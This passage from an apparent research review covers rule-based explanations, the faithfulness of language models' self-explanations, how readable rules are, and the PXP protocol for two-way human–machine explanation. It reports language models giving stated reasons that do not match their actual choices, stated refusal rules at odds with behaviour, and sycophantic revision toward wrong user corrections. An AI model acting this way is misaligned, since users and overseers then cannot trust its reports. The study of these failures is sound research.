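The Alan Turing Institute notes that Anchors needs a lot of sampling, may find no rule if the precision requirement is too strict, and has to divide continuous quantities into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. One rule for a loan model predicted a bad loan for credit scores of 649 or less. A user who would prefer 640 can't tell whether the model's behaviour changes at 649 or the explanation method drew the line there. *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that Anchors can leave a word out of its explanation if the word occurs too many times in the text. The method is still in use, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds it up by reusing and adapting rules already found.

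A logically sufficient reason removes the 5% allowance. It is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and dropping any fact from the set would lose that guarantee. To find one, a program starts with every fact about the case and tries dropping them one at a time. Each time, a logic solver checks whether any possible input matching the remaining facts would produce a different output. If one would, the program puts the fact back.

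On the earlier board, X held the top row and the centre. The program would have to keep each of the three top squares, but it could drop the centre and all of O's squares, because no arrangement of the other six squares can undo a completed top row. The solver would reject "O does not have three in a row" because 16 games ended in a draw.

To give this guarantee, the solver needs access to the model's internals and must account for every possible input, which is practical for trees and rule sets but very hard for large networks. Those inputs include some that could never occur, so a reason may include facts that make no difference in real cases. A case can also have several sufficient reasons. On the 22 boards where X completed two lines at once, a user could refute one line and the prediction would still stand because of the other.

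### Reasons in a language model's own words

A language model will state a rule for its answer if asked. It produces the rule the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the rule matches what produced the answer. Researchers cannot observe the true reason directly, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these tests vary across tasks and models.

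The broadest recent test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees, moral dilemmas and the like, and collected a yes-or-no answer and an explanation for each. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a real case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

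Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried some information about their behaviour. But an outsider could have supplied much of it. When Mayne and colleagues swapped in an explanation by a different company's model that had given the same answer, they still saw about nine-tenths of the gain. The remainder is small but consistent, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that others lack.

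Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, again killing the four men. A user who argued with it about active measures would have missed the actual reason for its choice.

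It is unclear how far larger models will solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, and found that the success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among the proprietary models. The two tests measure different abilities, so both findings may hold.

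General rules fare worse than explanations of single answers in a study of safety policies. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models when they would refuse requests in 45 categories of harm, then compared the stated rules with what the models did. Agreement was 0.25 for Llama 3.3, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.55 for GPT-4.1 and 0.80 for o4-mini, though the last figure leaves out the 29% of categories for which o4-mini stated no testable rule. In the most common violation, a model said it would refuse everything in a category and then complied with a request. The results probably overstate the problem somewhat, because many of the requests were reworded to test consistency and a keyword filter counted any substantial reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. DeepSeek-V3.1 also classified the rules, including its own, and all four models are now old.

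Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a test closer to what happens when a user answers back. Small open models chose among candidates and explained why they had rejected one of them, typically saying that its profile lacked some fact. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile did contain the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the model to choose again. For three models choosing among four candidates, this moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the original three with six candidates. Some of the stated reasons therefore affected the choice, but a user couldn't have known which.

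Stated rules are also unstable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, which undermines tests that assume fixed behaviour. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), two identical requests to a frontier model produced identical answers on the test cases, but the rules the model stated gave different results on 450 possible inputs. A user who corrects one of these rules may be correcting a rule that the model would not state if asked again.

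A system can avoid relying on the stated rule by giving the language model a narrower job. In the same study, three smaller models each converted all 30 written test reports into data fields without error. A conventional search program then recovered the correct rule from those fields. When two models instead wrote the changes to the decision rule themselves, both left out the same term. Their versions fitted every available record but made 1,575 errors on other inputs, so checking them against the records could not have revealed the mistake.

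## What a rule needs in order to be understood and answered

A rule can reflect exactly how a model decides and still be useless to the person who has to answer it. How well people understand a rule depends on what they are trying to do with it, and an exchange with a model involves three different tasks:

- Reading: with the rule on the screen, the person works out what it predicts for a case.
- Predicting the model: the person works out what the model itself will output. Researchers call this forward simulation.
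- Improving: the person changes the rule so that its predictions or its reasons get better.

People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. Anyone could correctly apply the single test in the bank's surrogate to all 100 applicants, but would mispredict the network's decision for ten of them. A user who understood the centre rule could predict the tic-tac-toe model's output on every board and still make the model worse by replacing that rule with the top-row clause.

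### How long a rule should be

Designers usually try to keep rules short. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, accept that short rules take less effort to read but question whether people find them more convincing. They call a rule comprehensible if people make few mistakes when applying it, justifiable if it fits what they already know, and plausible if they are likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but there is no good reason to believe it.

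In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much effort it takes to read rules. They wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules would recommend for an alien, check whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or decide whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The rules stayed on the screen, so all three tasks tested reading, although the researchers call the first one simulation.

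The rule sets ranged from two to ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to response time, so the longest sets took readers eight or nine seconds longer than the shortest. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and length had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would mostly have shown up as slower responses. They also analysed only 367 of their 900 recruits, because they excluded nearly all the others for failing practice questions. Some of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid, but the accuracy results only apply to people who could already read such rules.

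The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. Participants took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide what a changed fact would do than to work out a recommendation, and made more mistakes. This is a concern for turn-taking explanations because a user who is thinking about deleting a condition must similarly judge whether the prediction would change without it.

Earlier studies conflict on whether shorter rules are better. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people using larger models gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students which of two models was easier to understand. The students preferred larger models for data about labour, which they probably knew something about, and smaller ones for data about contact lenses. In a 1993 study, medical experts rejected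 a decision tree's rules because they were too short.

A short rule can identify something without describing it in much detail. "It has a trunk" picks out an elephant, but a description that adds the size, grey skin, tusks and big ears sounds more like an explanation. The same choice between short and long rules arises in rule learning. In a well-known dataset of mushrooms, one learned rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul smell. Another requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The first covers 2,160 mushrooms and the second 2,192, all of them poisonous.

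Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of rules like these and asked which was more plausible. They then calculated how closely preference followed length, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and a positive number means people preferred longer rules.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation of preference with length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
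| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. People did not prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects.

People preferred longer rules partly because they misread "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include friends who are not colleagues. In a rule, "friends and colleagues" would mean only people who are both. The researchers repeated the test with new participants, whose entry quiz required them to recognise that a rule with two incompatible conditions could never apply. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for those about mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for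 mushrooms.

This misreading could lead users to make corrections that do the opposite of what they intend. Suppose a loan officer wants the clause "income is at least 40,000 AND debts are below 10,000" to cover graduates as well, and adds "AND has a degree". The officer thinks the clause now covers more people, but it covers fewer. An interface could show the mistake by displaying how many past applicants the clause covered before and after the edit.

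The preference among people who did understand "and" suggests that a user may accept a long rule because it sounds thorough. A system that counts acceptance as confirmation would then partly reward length.

### Familiar words and named concepts

The words in a rule can matter as much as its length. Fürnkranz and colleagues give examples of learned rules that predict whether a city has a high quality of living. People gave high ratings to a rule about cities that had hosted the Summer Olympics, but low ratings to one about cities where musicians had made at least one record and at least 22 companies or organisations were based. Both rules are easy to apply and predict well, but few people would mention record-making as a reason to live somewhere.

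Lage and colleagues tested rules that defined their own concepts, which were combinations of conditions that came up more than once. The researchers either named each concept on a separate line or wrote it out in full wherever it occurred. Each additional concept added about six seconds to the response time, far more than an additional line did. Participants were slower when the concepts were named, by about 13 seconds in the medical setting and 8 seconds in the food setting, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that readers may have lost time because they had to resolve two lines, the definition and the rule that used it.

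This result may not weaken the case for letting people say "three in a row" instead of listing 24 conditions, because everyone who plays tic-tac-toe already knows what the phrase means. The names in the experiment were new, and every question required the reader to use all the concepts. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. A loan officer can probably read "debt ratio" without looking it up, but a label an algorithm has invented for a group of conditions is likely to slow the officer down, at least until it becomes familiar.

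### Thresholds people can judge

Many conditions in rules contain a number, and people may agree with a condition without knowing what its number should be. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Editable XAI* when they asked 14 people from a university to write and edit rules. Each participant worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. For each task, they received a guideline rule, could see the accuracy of their own rule as they changed it, and explained their thinking aloud.

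Help with thresholds was one of the participants' most frequent requests. One participant wanted to know the normal resting blood pressure. Another had heard that a well-paid job did not require a degree but did not know what age to use as a cut-off. Participants often tried several values around a first guess to see whether accuracy improved. This method finds a number that fits the data, but it doesn't show whether the number is meaningful.

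A user's disagreement with a threshold is hard to interpret. A cardiologist who changes a blood pressure limit from 133 to 140 may be applying a clinical standard, while a student who makes the same change may be guessing. Chen and colleagues recommend that systems suggest values near the user's guess, based on the data or on knowledge of the subject, and leave the rest of the rule unchanged. They built this into an editing tool called CoExplain. Showing a reference point, such as the normal range, beside the number would also help.

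### Order, overlap and negation

In an ordered list of rules, the first rule that matches a case decides the prediction. The meaning of each line therefore depends on all the lines above it. The earlier exception to the centre rule can take this form:

IF O has three in a row
THEN predict "X does not win"
ELSE IF X holds the centre
THEN predict "X wins".

Someone who reads the second rule alone will think it covers 458 boards. In the list it covers only 374, because the first rule already covers the other 84. A user who offered one of those 84 boards as a counterexample would be correcting a mistake the model does not make. In a list of ten rules, a reader has to check that the first nine don't apply before relying on the last.

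Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from an unordered set of rules than from an ordered list. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a similar result. In a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, respondents used several kinds of rule model to predict the outcomes of credit card cases, and they were least accurate with one of the ordered lists. The models also differed in size, so the order may not have been the cause.

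Unordered rules avoid this problem but can overlap. If two overlapping rules predict the same outcome, refuting one leaves the prediction unchanged, as on the boards where X completed two lines at once. If they predict different outcomes, the system needs a way to choose between them, and the user needs to know what it is. Designers of rule-learning algorithms have worked hard to reduce overlap. Lage and colleagues tested one aspect of overlap by repeating conditions in two to five lines, and found no significant effect on speed or accuracy. They conclude that designers should pay more attention to length and new concepts.

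Negation has had less attention, and Lage and colleagues did not vary it, but there are logical reasons to expect it to make explanations longer. One complete line explains why X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. Explaining why X has not won requires pointing out a gap in each of the eight lines, which takes at least three squares. Similarly, a bank can explain an approval with the one clause that held, but to explain a refusal, it has to cover every clause that failed.

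### Text, tables and flowcharts

The same rule can appear as a sentence, a row in a table or a path through a flowchart. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people followed a list of rules more easily than the same rules in paragraphs. Colouring the conditions and outcomes differently made the rules easier to scan. Whether a rule was written as "if A, then B" or "B, if A" also affected speed and accuracy, so the result of comparing two kinds of model can depend on how their rules are displayed.

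The evidence on tables and trees is mixed. Lage and colleagues report that people in a 1992 study of games preferred decision trees to tables. In Huysmans and colleagues' study of credit scoring, people preferred tables and were more accurate with them. The two studies used different subjects and tasks, so neither shows that one format is better in general. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspect that trees might keep readers from misreading "and", because a reader can see that a case has to meet one condition to reach the next, but they did not test this.

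Figures shown beside a rule also influence people. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed each rule about films with the number it covered and its precision, which is the percentage of those films it predicted correctly. In one pair, a rule that English-language films get bad ratings was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. A narrower rule, for English-language films released in 2010, was right for 29 of 55, or 53%.

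Participants tended to prefer the rule with the higher precision, with a correlation of 0.24, but the number of films had no significant effect. They should have considered that number, because chance alone could easily move a percentage based on only 55 films by six or seven points. The narrower rule's one-point advantage therefore means nothing. Showing only the precision can make a rule based on a few cases look better than it is. A range, such as 40% to 66%, would be harder to misread.

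### Rules that make people worse

The participants in these experiments had the rules in front of them, but in the game experiments by Ai and colleagues, people studied an explanation and then played without it. This is closer to predicting a model, because the player has to find the move that follows from the learned rules. Some of the explanations did harm, so the conditions under which explanations help matter to anyone designing an exchange.

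The researchers needed a game that nobody had already mastered, so they disguised tic-tac-toe as the Island Game, which has the same moves and winning lines. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by controlling all three territories on an island or three instances of the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then faced 15 rotated or mirrored versions of the first set. During training, everyone found out which moves were correct, but only one group saw explanations, in words and pictures, generated from the machine's rules.

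The explanations used the idea of a pair, which is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, for example, a player should make a move that creates exactly two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can then block only one of the two pairs. The rule for winning in three moves is longer because it has to describe a first move, the position after the opponent's reply and the two-move win that follows.

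Ai and colleagues propose two limits, which together they call a cognitive window. The first concerns learning. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible rules, and set a limit on how many possibilities a group of people can handle:

B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here m is the number of templates for building a clause, p the number of concepts available, j the largest number of conditions in a clause, and n the number of clauses that everyone in the group can grasp. The explanation is expected to do harm if learning the rules requires searching more than B possibilities. With four templates, three concepts and at most two conditions per clause, each extra clause multiplies the number of possibilities by 108, so two clauses allow 11,664 and three allow about 1.26 million.

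The second limit is that an explained rule should help only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem with only the most basic knowledge of the game. The researchers estimate this work by adding up the symbols a person has to process, so one move on a nine-square board counts as 34 units. The rule about pairs meets this condition for two-move wins because the player can count pairs instead of imagining every reply the opponent might make. A version that uses only legal moves and wins has to express the same idea through negation, by saying that after this move the opponent has no reply that prevents a win.

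The trials support the general pattern, but the formula is not much use for deciding in advance how long a rule may be, because it depends on n, which researchers have to measure by testing the people concerned. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a follow-up, reports that people could learn only some of a simple game's rules when the description was long. A half-remembered rule may do harm because people follow the part they remember instead of their own strategy. That danger is greater for a loan officer who has to anticipate the model's decisions from memory than for one who can look at the rule while replying.

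Baskar and colleagues similarly conclude from their case studies that putting an explanation in logical form may not be enough to make it intelligible.

### Rule sets too large to read

A model's rules may each be clear but too numerous for anyone to read. In *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic*, Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan (2026) converted a random forest of 100 trees into 9,939 different rules. The forest classified the movements of fishing vessels as forward travel, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring, and was right in 99.33% of 4,798 test cases. Reading all the rules at 30 seconds each would take more than 80 hours.

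A program first removed 113 rules that contradicted others and 311 that were redundant, without losing accuracy. The researchers then used filters to find rules that made no sense for ships. They found 144 that identified a vessel as entering or leaving port regardless of its distance from a port, and 53 that identified a vessel as anchored with no upper limit on its speed. They removed 612 rules in all at this stage, and accuracy ended where it had started, at 99.33%, a high score that had not revealed such rules.

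The unchanged score also shows that correcting one rule may achieve little. For each vessel, one rule from each of the 100 trees votes, so a user who gets the system to drop a bad rule changes one vote in a hundred. One of the machine learning experts who assessed the method objected that it examines rules in isolation and does not fully capture how the votes combine, and added that deleting even a redundant rule could shift the balance of votes.

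With a model like this, it makes more sense to answer many rules at once. The researchers' objection to the 144 rules amounted to a general requirement that any rule about ports must mention the distance to one. They applied such requirements by hand, which took a lot of work, and suggest that future systems could check every rule against requirements that experts state directly. People can judge such a requirement without reading thousands of rules, although they need some overview of the model to know which requirements to check.

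### From understanding a rule to improving it

Developers seem to have little trouble reading rules. *AIMEE* (2023) describes a tool that shows AI developers the rules behind a model's decisions and lets them edit those rules to change the model. In two studies with 23 participants in total, the developers interpreted the rules correctly and described them as beneficial in some ways but not in others. Editing rules should spare developers from changing individual rows of data, but being able to read the rules correctly does not mean their edits would improve a model.

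All 14 participants in Chen and colleagues' study managed to write and edit rules for all three tasks, not just read them, but improving the rules was harder. The guideline rules were more accurate than the participants' own, but most participants preferred rules that made sense to them. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". The same participant had reasoned that people want a bigger living room, but that enough bedrooms could still make a house expensive.

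After seeing real cases and their outcomes, most participants revised their rules several times but often struggled to reach an accuracy they were happy with. One gave up on the original rules after four rounds and started again. Others could tell that a rule was incomplete but not which part to change. They wanted suggestions that would refine a branch or add detail while keeping the core of their rules.

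The participants were mostly students in their early twenties, and few had studied the subjects they worked on, such as heart disease, so experts might do better. Preferring rules that make sense can also be reasonable, because a rule that fits the available cases slightly better may do so by accident, and a person's knowledge of the subject can be a reason to distrust it. But the person may be wrong too, and a system that receives an edited rule can't tell from the edit alone whether the person was right.

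An expert may find problems that editing a rule cannot fix. Andrienko and colleagues showed an epidemiologist a second model, which predicted Covid-19 levels in Spanish provinces from earlier infection levels and people's movements. Some of the displays were hard to interpret, but with the researchers' help the expert found two weaknesses. The model treated each week's infection level separately and so missed whether cases were rising or falling, and it had no data on travel between regions. The developers would have to give the model new inputs to fix these problems. An interface that accepts only changes to existing rules would therefore have excluded the expert's most useful feedback.

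## How the two explanations are compared

Once the model and the user have each given a prediction and a reason, the system must check whether the reasons agree before it can use the reply sensibly. In the tic-tac-toe exchange, both sides predict that X wins, but the model's reason is the centre square and the user's is the top row. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust's two-message pattern includes both reasons but does not compare them. Baskar and colleagues add the comparison in PXP, a protocol in which each party checks the other's prediction and explanation against its own and labels its reply with the result.

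The protocol treats the person and the machine alike. Each is an agent with a hypothesis, which is whatever the agent currently uses to make predictions, and a store of past cases. The store also records the predictions and explanations that the agent has received and who sent them. Each agent has five functions:

- PREDICT applies the hypothesis to a case and returns a prediction.
- EXPLAIN returns the reason for that prediction.
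- LEARN takes the current hypothesis and the stored cases and returns a hypothesis, which may be new.
- MATCH takes two predictions and returns "true" if they count as the same.
- AGREE takes two explanations and returns "true" if they count as the same.

Baskar and colleagues leave the details of MATCH and AGREE to the designer. MATCH is usually easy to define. Labels match if they are equal, and numbers might match if they are close enough. AGREE is much harder. For logical rules, they suggest that two clauses agree if each subsumes the other, which roughly means that they contain the same conditions apart from order and repetition. By this standard, "X holds the centre" disagrees with "X holds the centre, top-left and bottom-right squares", although the longer clause only completes the shorter one. A designer could instead compare the cases that the clauses cover. At least one of the centre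 rule and the top-row clause applies to 524 boards, but both apply to only 12 of them, so they would disagree by this measure too. For explanations in ordinary language, the designer may need a separate trained model to judge agreement.

### Four cases and four tags

An agent that receives a message about a case stores it, works out its own prediction and explanation, and compares them with the ones it received. The result determines the tag on its reply:

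| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| Predictions differ | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

If only one of the two comparisons fails, the agent runs LEARN on its store, which now includes the new message, and produces a new prediction and explanation. If both now agree with what the other party sent, the agent replies REVISE. Otherwise it replies REFUTE. Either way, it sends its latest prediction and explanation with the tag. Two other tags, INIT and TERM, open and close the session.

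An agent therefore sends REVISE only when it has fully adopted the other party's position. An agent that changed its reason but moved only partway toward that position would have to send REFUTE.

Under REJECT, an agent that disagrees about both the prediction and the reason doesn't run LEARN at that point. It learns from the exchange only if the other party closes the session. This is strange because a doctor who thinks the diagnosis and the reason are both wrong may have the most to teach.

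With logical rules, the bottom-left case should rarely arise, because each clause includes its outcome, so two clauses that agree also make the same prediction. The case can easily arise with written reports, for instance when two radiologists describe the same shadow but draw different conclusions from it.

### A session about one board

The earlier board, where X holds the top row and the centre, shows how the tags work. The model opens with INIT, predicting a win for X because X holds the centre. The user also predicts a win for X, but because of the top row. Nothing in the model's message changes the user's view, so the user replies REFUTE. The model runs LEARN, finds a hypothesis that explains this board by the top row, and replies REVISE. The user sends RATIFY, and the model closes the session with TERM.

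LEARN could have changed the model in three ways that all produce the same five tags, so the tags do not show which change it made. It could have replaced the centre rule with the user's clause, which would make the model less accurate overall. It could have added the clause to the old rule with an "or", which would make the model more accurate. Or it could have memorised the user's reason for this one board and changed nothing else.

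### When an exchange counts as intelligible

Baskar and colleagues define intelligibility by the tags each agent sends. A session is one-way intelligible for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both agents. The session about the board is two-way intelligible because the user ratified and the model revised.

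The definition is meant to capture six axioms, which state more directly when one party can make sense of the other's explanation. A person's explanation is intelligible to the machine if any of these conditions holds:

- Machine-Confirmation: the machine ratifies the explanation.
- Machine-Refutability: the machine refutes it.
- Machine-Performance: the explanation improves the machine's performance.

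The other three apply the same conditions in the opposite direction. A machine's explanation is intelligible to a person if any of these holds:

- Human-Confirmation: the person ratifies the explanation.
- Human-Refutability: the person refutes it.
- Human-Performance: the explanation improves the person's performance.

A refutation counts as evidence of understanding under the axioms but not under the definition. Baskar and colleagues explain the difference using the example of a mathematical proof. If the recipient replies REFUTE and ends the session, the tag alone doesn't show whether the recipient found a faulty step or couldn't follow the proof.

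In the chest X-ray session, the paper's leading example, the radiologist pointed out the missed opacification and the system could not reply, so the tags are INIT, REFUTE and TERM. The radiologist had plainly understood the explanation, as Human-Refutability implies, but the session does not meet the definition of one-way intelligibility.

Working afterwards from the radiologist's notes, Baskar and colleagues tagged 17 of the radiologist's 30 sessions as RATIFY, 11 as REFUTE and 2 as REJECT. Only the 17 count as one-way intelligible for the radiologist, and no session is two-way intelligible. The tagging did not quite follow their own table. The radiologist considered five of the predictions wrong and none of the five explanations adequate, so a strict reading would make all five sessions REJECT. Baskar and colleagues used that tag only for the two sessions in which the radiologist offered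 no clarification. This is sensible, since a specific objection is good evidence of understanding, but the protocol tests only whether the two sides agree.

Baskar and colleagues prove that if a session meets the definition of one-way intelligibility for an agent, then one of the axioms about that agent holds, provided that adopting the other party's view always improves performance. The result depends heavily on this condition, which fails in the session about the board if LEARN replaces the old rule, because the model adopts a true reason and makes 196 more mistakes.

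However, people's explanations often improve a machine's performance. Baskar and colleagues revisit a drug design experiment in which researchers gave chemical knowledge in logical form, such as known ring structures, to two kinds of neural network. One network did better with this knowledge on 71 of 73 datasets and worse on 2. The other did better on 63, the same on 9 and worse on 1. Both received the same knowledge, so how well a machine can use an explanation depends partly on the machine. The benefit went only from people to machines, because chemists could not understand the resulting networks.

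The best example of an exchange that worked in both directions over a long period is still PEIRS, the pathology system from the early 1990s. It started with about 200 rules and grew to 950 over roughly 120 working days, as a pathologist with no programming background corrected it. Each correction followed the pattern REFUTE, REVISE, RATIFY. The system interpreted about 500 reports a day and gave the right answer for the right reason about 92% of the time. A commercial successor using the same method was interpreting about 8,000 reports a day when it went out of use in October 2022.

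### When sessions end

Nothing in the basic protocol stops two agents from exchanging messages forever. Baskar and colleagues prove that every session ends if two conditions hold.

The agents must be compatible, meaning that their MATCH and AGREE functions give the same answers about everything they send each other in the session. If a user compares reasons by meaning and a model compares them by wording, the user might ratify a reason that the model then treats as different from its own, and the two could get stuck in a loop. Compatibility prevents such loops, but the agents can still repeat themselves, for example by answering each REFUTE with another. A modified protocol, PXP(k), therefore allows each kind of repetition at most k times, so the session must end, though possibly in a stalemate.

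Compatibility is a hard condition for a person to meet. A revision matches the last message by definition, so a compatible partner can only ratify it or close the session. Yet Baskar and colleagues also describe sessions with several rounds of refutation and revision. In the logs of ACUITY, a tool that learns rules for detecting cyber-attacks from an expert's corrections, the system builds a rule to fit the expert's example, and the expert immediately rebuts the rule. People often notice a new fault only after the old one is fixed. Someone who does this is not compatible in the formal sense, so the proof that the session will end no longer applies.

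Without an infallible source, the two parties can end a session in agreement and still be wrong. Baskar and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for sessions where one party has already learned the true outcome from such a source. If the parties judge matches consistently and the session ends in agreement, both will predict the true outcome, but their reason for it may still be wrong.

### PXP with a language model

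Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, built a version of PXP for language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since overtaken by newer models, diagnosed chest X-rays in one task and proposed ways of making drug molecules in the other. Each condition had 20 sessions, each with one case and a limit of ten messages.

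For the X-ray sessions, the researchers used a fixed database of 20 images, with diagnoses and reports written by experts, in place of a radiologist. A program checked whether the model's diagnosis matched the recorded one, and a second language model judged whether the two reports were consistent. Consistency is a weak standard of agreement, because a vague report can be consistent with a detailed one while leaving out everything important. Any mistake by the second model would also have produced a wrong tag.

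In the main run for the drug molecules, one of the authors, a chemist, assessed the model's proposals, although the paper also describes this run as a simulation with a database. Two chemists then held 20 sessions each. Chemist 1 knew less chemistry than chemist 2 but more about computing.

In the table below, a party "never objected" if all its replies were RATIFY or REVISE. The X-ray figures are medians of five runs.

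| Sessions, out of 20 | X-rays | Drugs, main run | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Human side never objected | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Human side never objected and revised at least once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model never objected | 19 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Model never objected and revised at least once | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Adapting Michie's terms, Mestha and colleagues call a session strongly intelligible for a party that never objected, and ultra-strongly intelligible if that party also revised at least once. No session was ultra-strongly intelligible for the human side. This was inevitable in the X-ray sessions, where the human side was a fixed database that couldn't revise anything. The chemists could revise, but the definition excludes any session in which a chemist objected first and revised later, so the result doesn't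 show that the chemists learned nothing from the model.

In the main drug run, the chemist and the model agreed within three messages in 8 of the 20 sessions. They agreed in another 7 after some refutation and revision. Mestha and colleagues attribute some of the quick agreement to how much the model already knew, so the later agreements are better evidence that it could act on written feedback.

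The model's accuracy on test data rose as sessions got longer in the X-ray and main drug runs. Mestha and colleagues plot this trend but do not state its size. In these runs, the model could revise its prediction only if the revision improved its accuracy on a separate set of validation cases. The sessions with the two chemists had no such check, and a session could count as intelligible for the model even if the model's performance did not improve, which Mestha and colleagues call paradoxical. This result would be expected if the tags measure agreement and the accuracy gains came from the validation check.

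### Agreement without understanding

Across the 60 drug sessions in the table, the human objected at least once in 33 and the model in 3. The chemists may have been nearly always right and the model may have recognised it, but a model that gave way whenever a chemist objected would have produced much the same record.

The program's tagging makes it harder to tell these apart. In the original protocol, an agent has to reach the other party's prediction and reason before it can send REVISE. The program that Mestha and colleagues wrote can use REVISE whenever the model's new answer differs from its previous one, even if the model has swapped one wrong diagnosis for another. Language models also vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the feedback. Even when a revision is correct, the model could have copied the diagnosis it had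 just received, because each message includes the sender's prediction and explanation.

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. PXP's only defence against it is the assumption that LEARN improves performance. Suppose a tic-tac-toe model starts with the perfect rule of eight lines, and a user objects that X wins by holding the centre. A model that understood the objection would refute it, perhaps by showing one of the 92 boards on which X holds the centre and has not won. A sycophantic model would adopt the centre rule and send REVISE, and the user would ratify. The session would count as two-way intelligible, even though the model's correct predictions would fall from 958 to 606.

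A direct test would be to send the model some deliberately wrong corrections. Suppose that 80% of users' corrections are right, which is roughly what Stumpf and colleagues found when users disagreed with the email classifiers. If a model revises after 90% of right corrections and 80% of wrong ones, then a correction that leads to a revision has an 82% chance of being right. That is barely above the original 80%, so an observer learns almost nothing from the revision. If the model revises after only 20% of wrong corrections, the chance rises to 95%.

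Rastogi's 2026 experiment used a related control, adding an irrelevant sentence in place of the fact a model had identified as missing. Some models responded more to the fact, which suggests that its content affected their responses, but others showed no clear difference. Nobody told these models that they were wrong, so the experiment does not show how they would respond to a user who insisted.

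The validation check is a partial remedy. It should block many revisions that follow from bad advice, as long as the validation cases resemble later cases. But it measures only the accuracy of predictions, which stays the same if a language model keeps its diagnosis and changes its stated reason. The check therefore can't show whether the new reason is better or merely agrees with the user.

People can also defer to the model. Chemist 1 raised no objections in 12 of 20 sessions, while chemist 2, who had more chemical expertise, raised none in 7 of 20. Mestha and colleagues investigated why chemist 1 had more intelligible sessions and attributed it to chance, because the model can produce very different plans for the same molecule. Chance is plausible with 20 sessions each, but the same difference would appear if a less knowledgeable person let more errors pass, and PXP would record this as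 greater intelligibility.

### A user whose rules are reliable but incomplete

*Designing an XAI Interface for Tree-Based ML Models* (2024), by researchers at CRIL, a computer science laboratory at the University of Artois in France, presents a protocol for a user and a model based on decision trees. The model makes a prediction for every case, but some of its predictions are wrong. The user's rules cover only some cases, but they are reliable and never contradict each other, so the model should give way when the two conflict. The protocol is meant to help the user decide whether to accept each prediction, to improve later predictions with the user's knowledge, and to fill gaps in the user's rules with what the model has learned.

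PXP can't easily represent a user who has no rule for a case. Its PREDICT function has to return a prediction for every case, and an agent can leave its prediction or explanation blank only when it opens a session. A loan officer with no rule for an applicant would have to invent one before replying.

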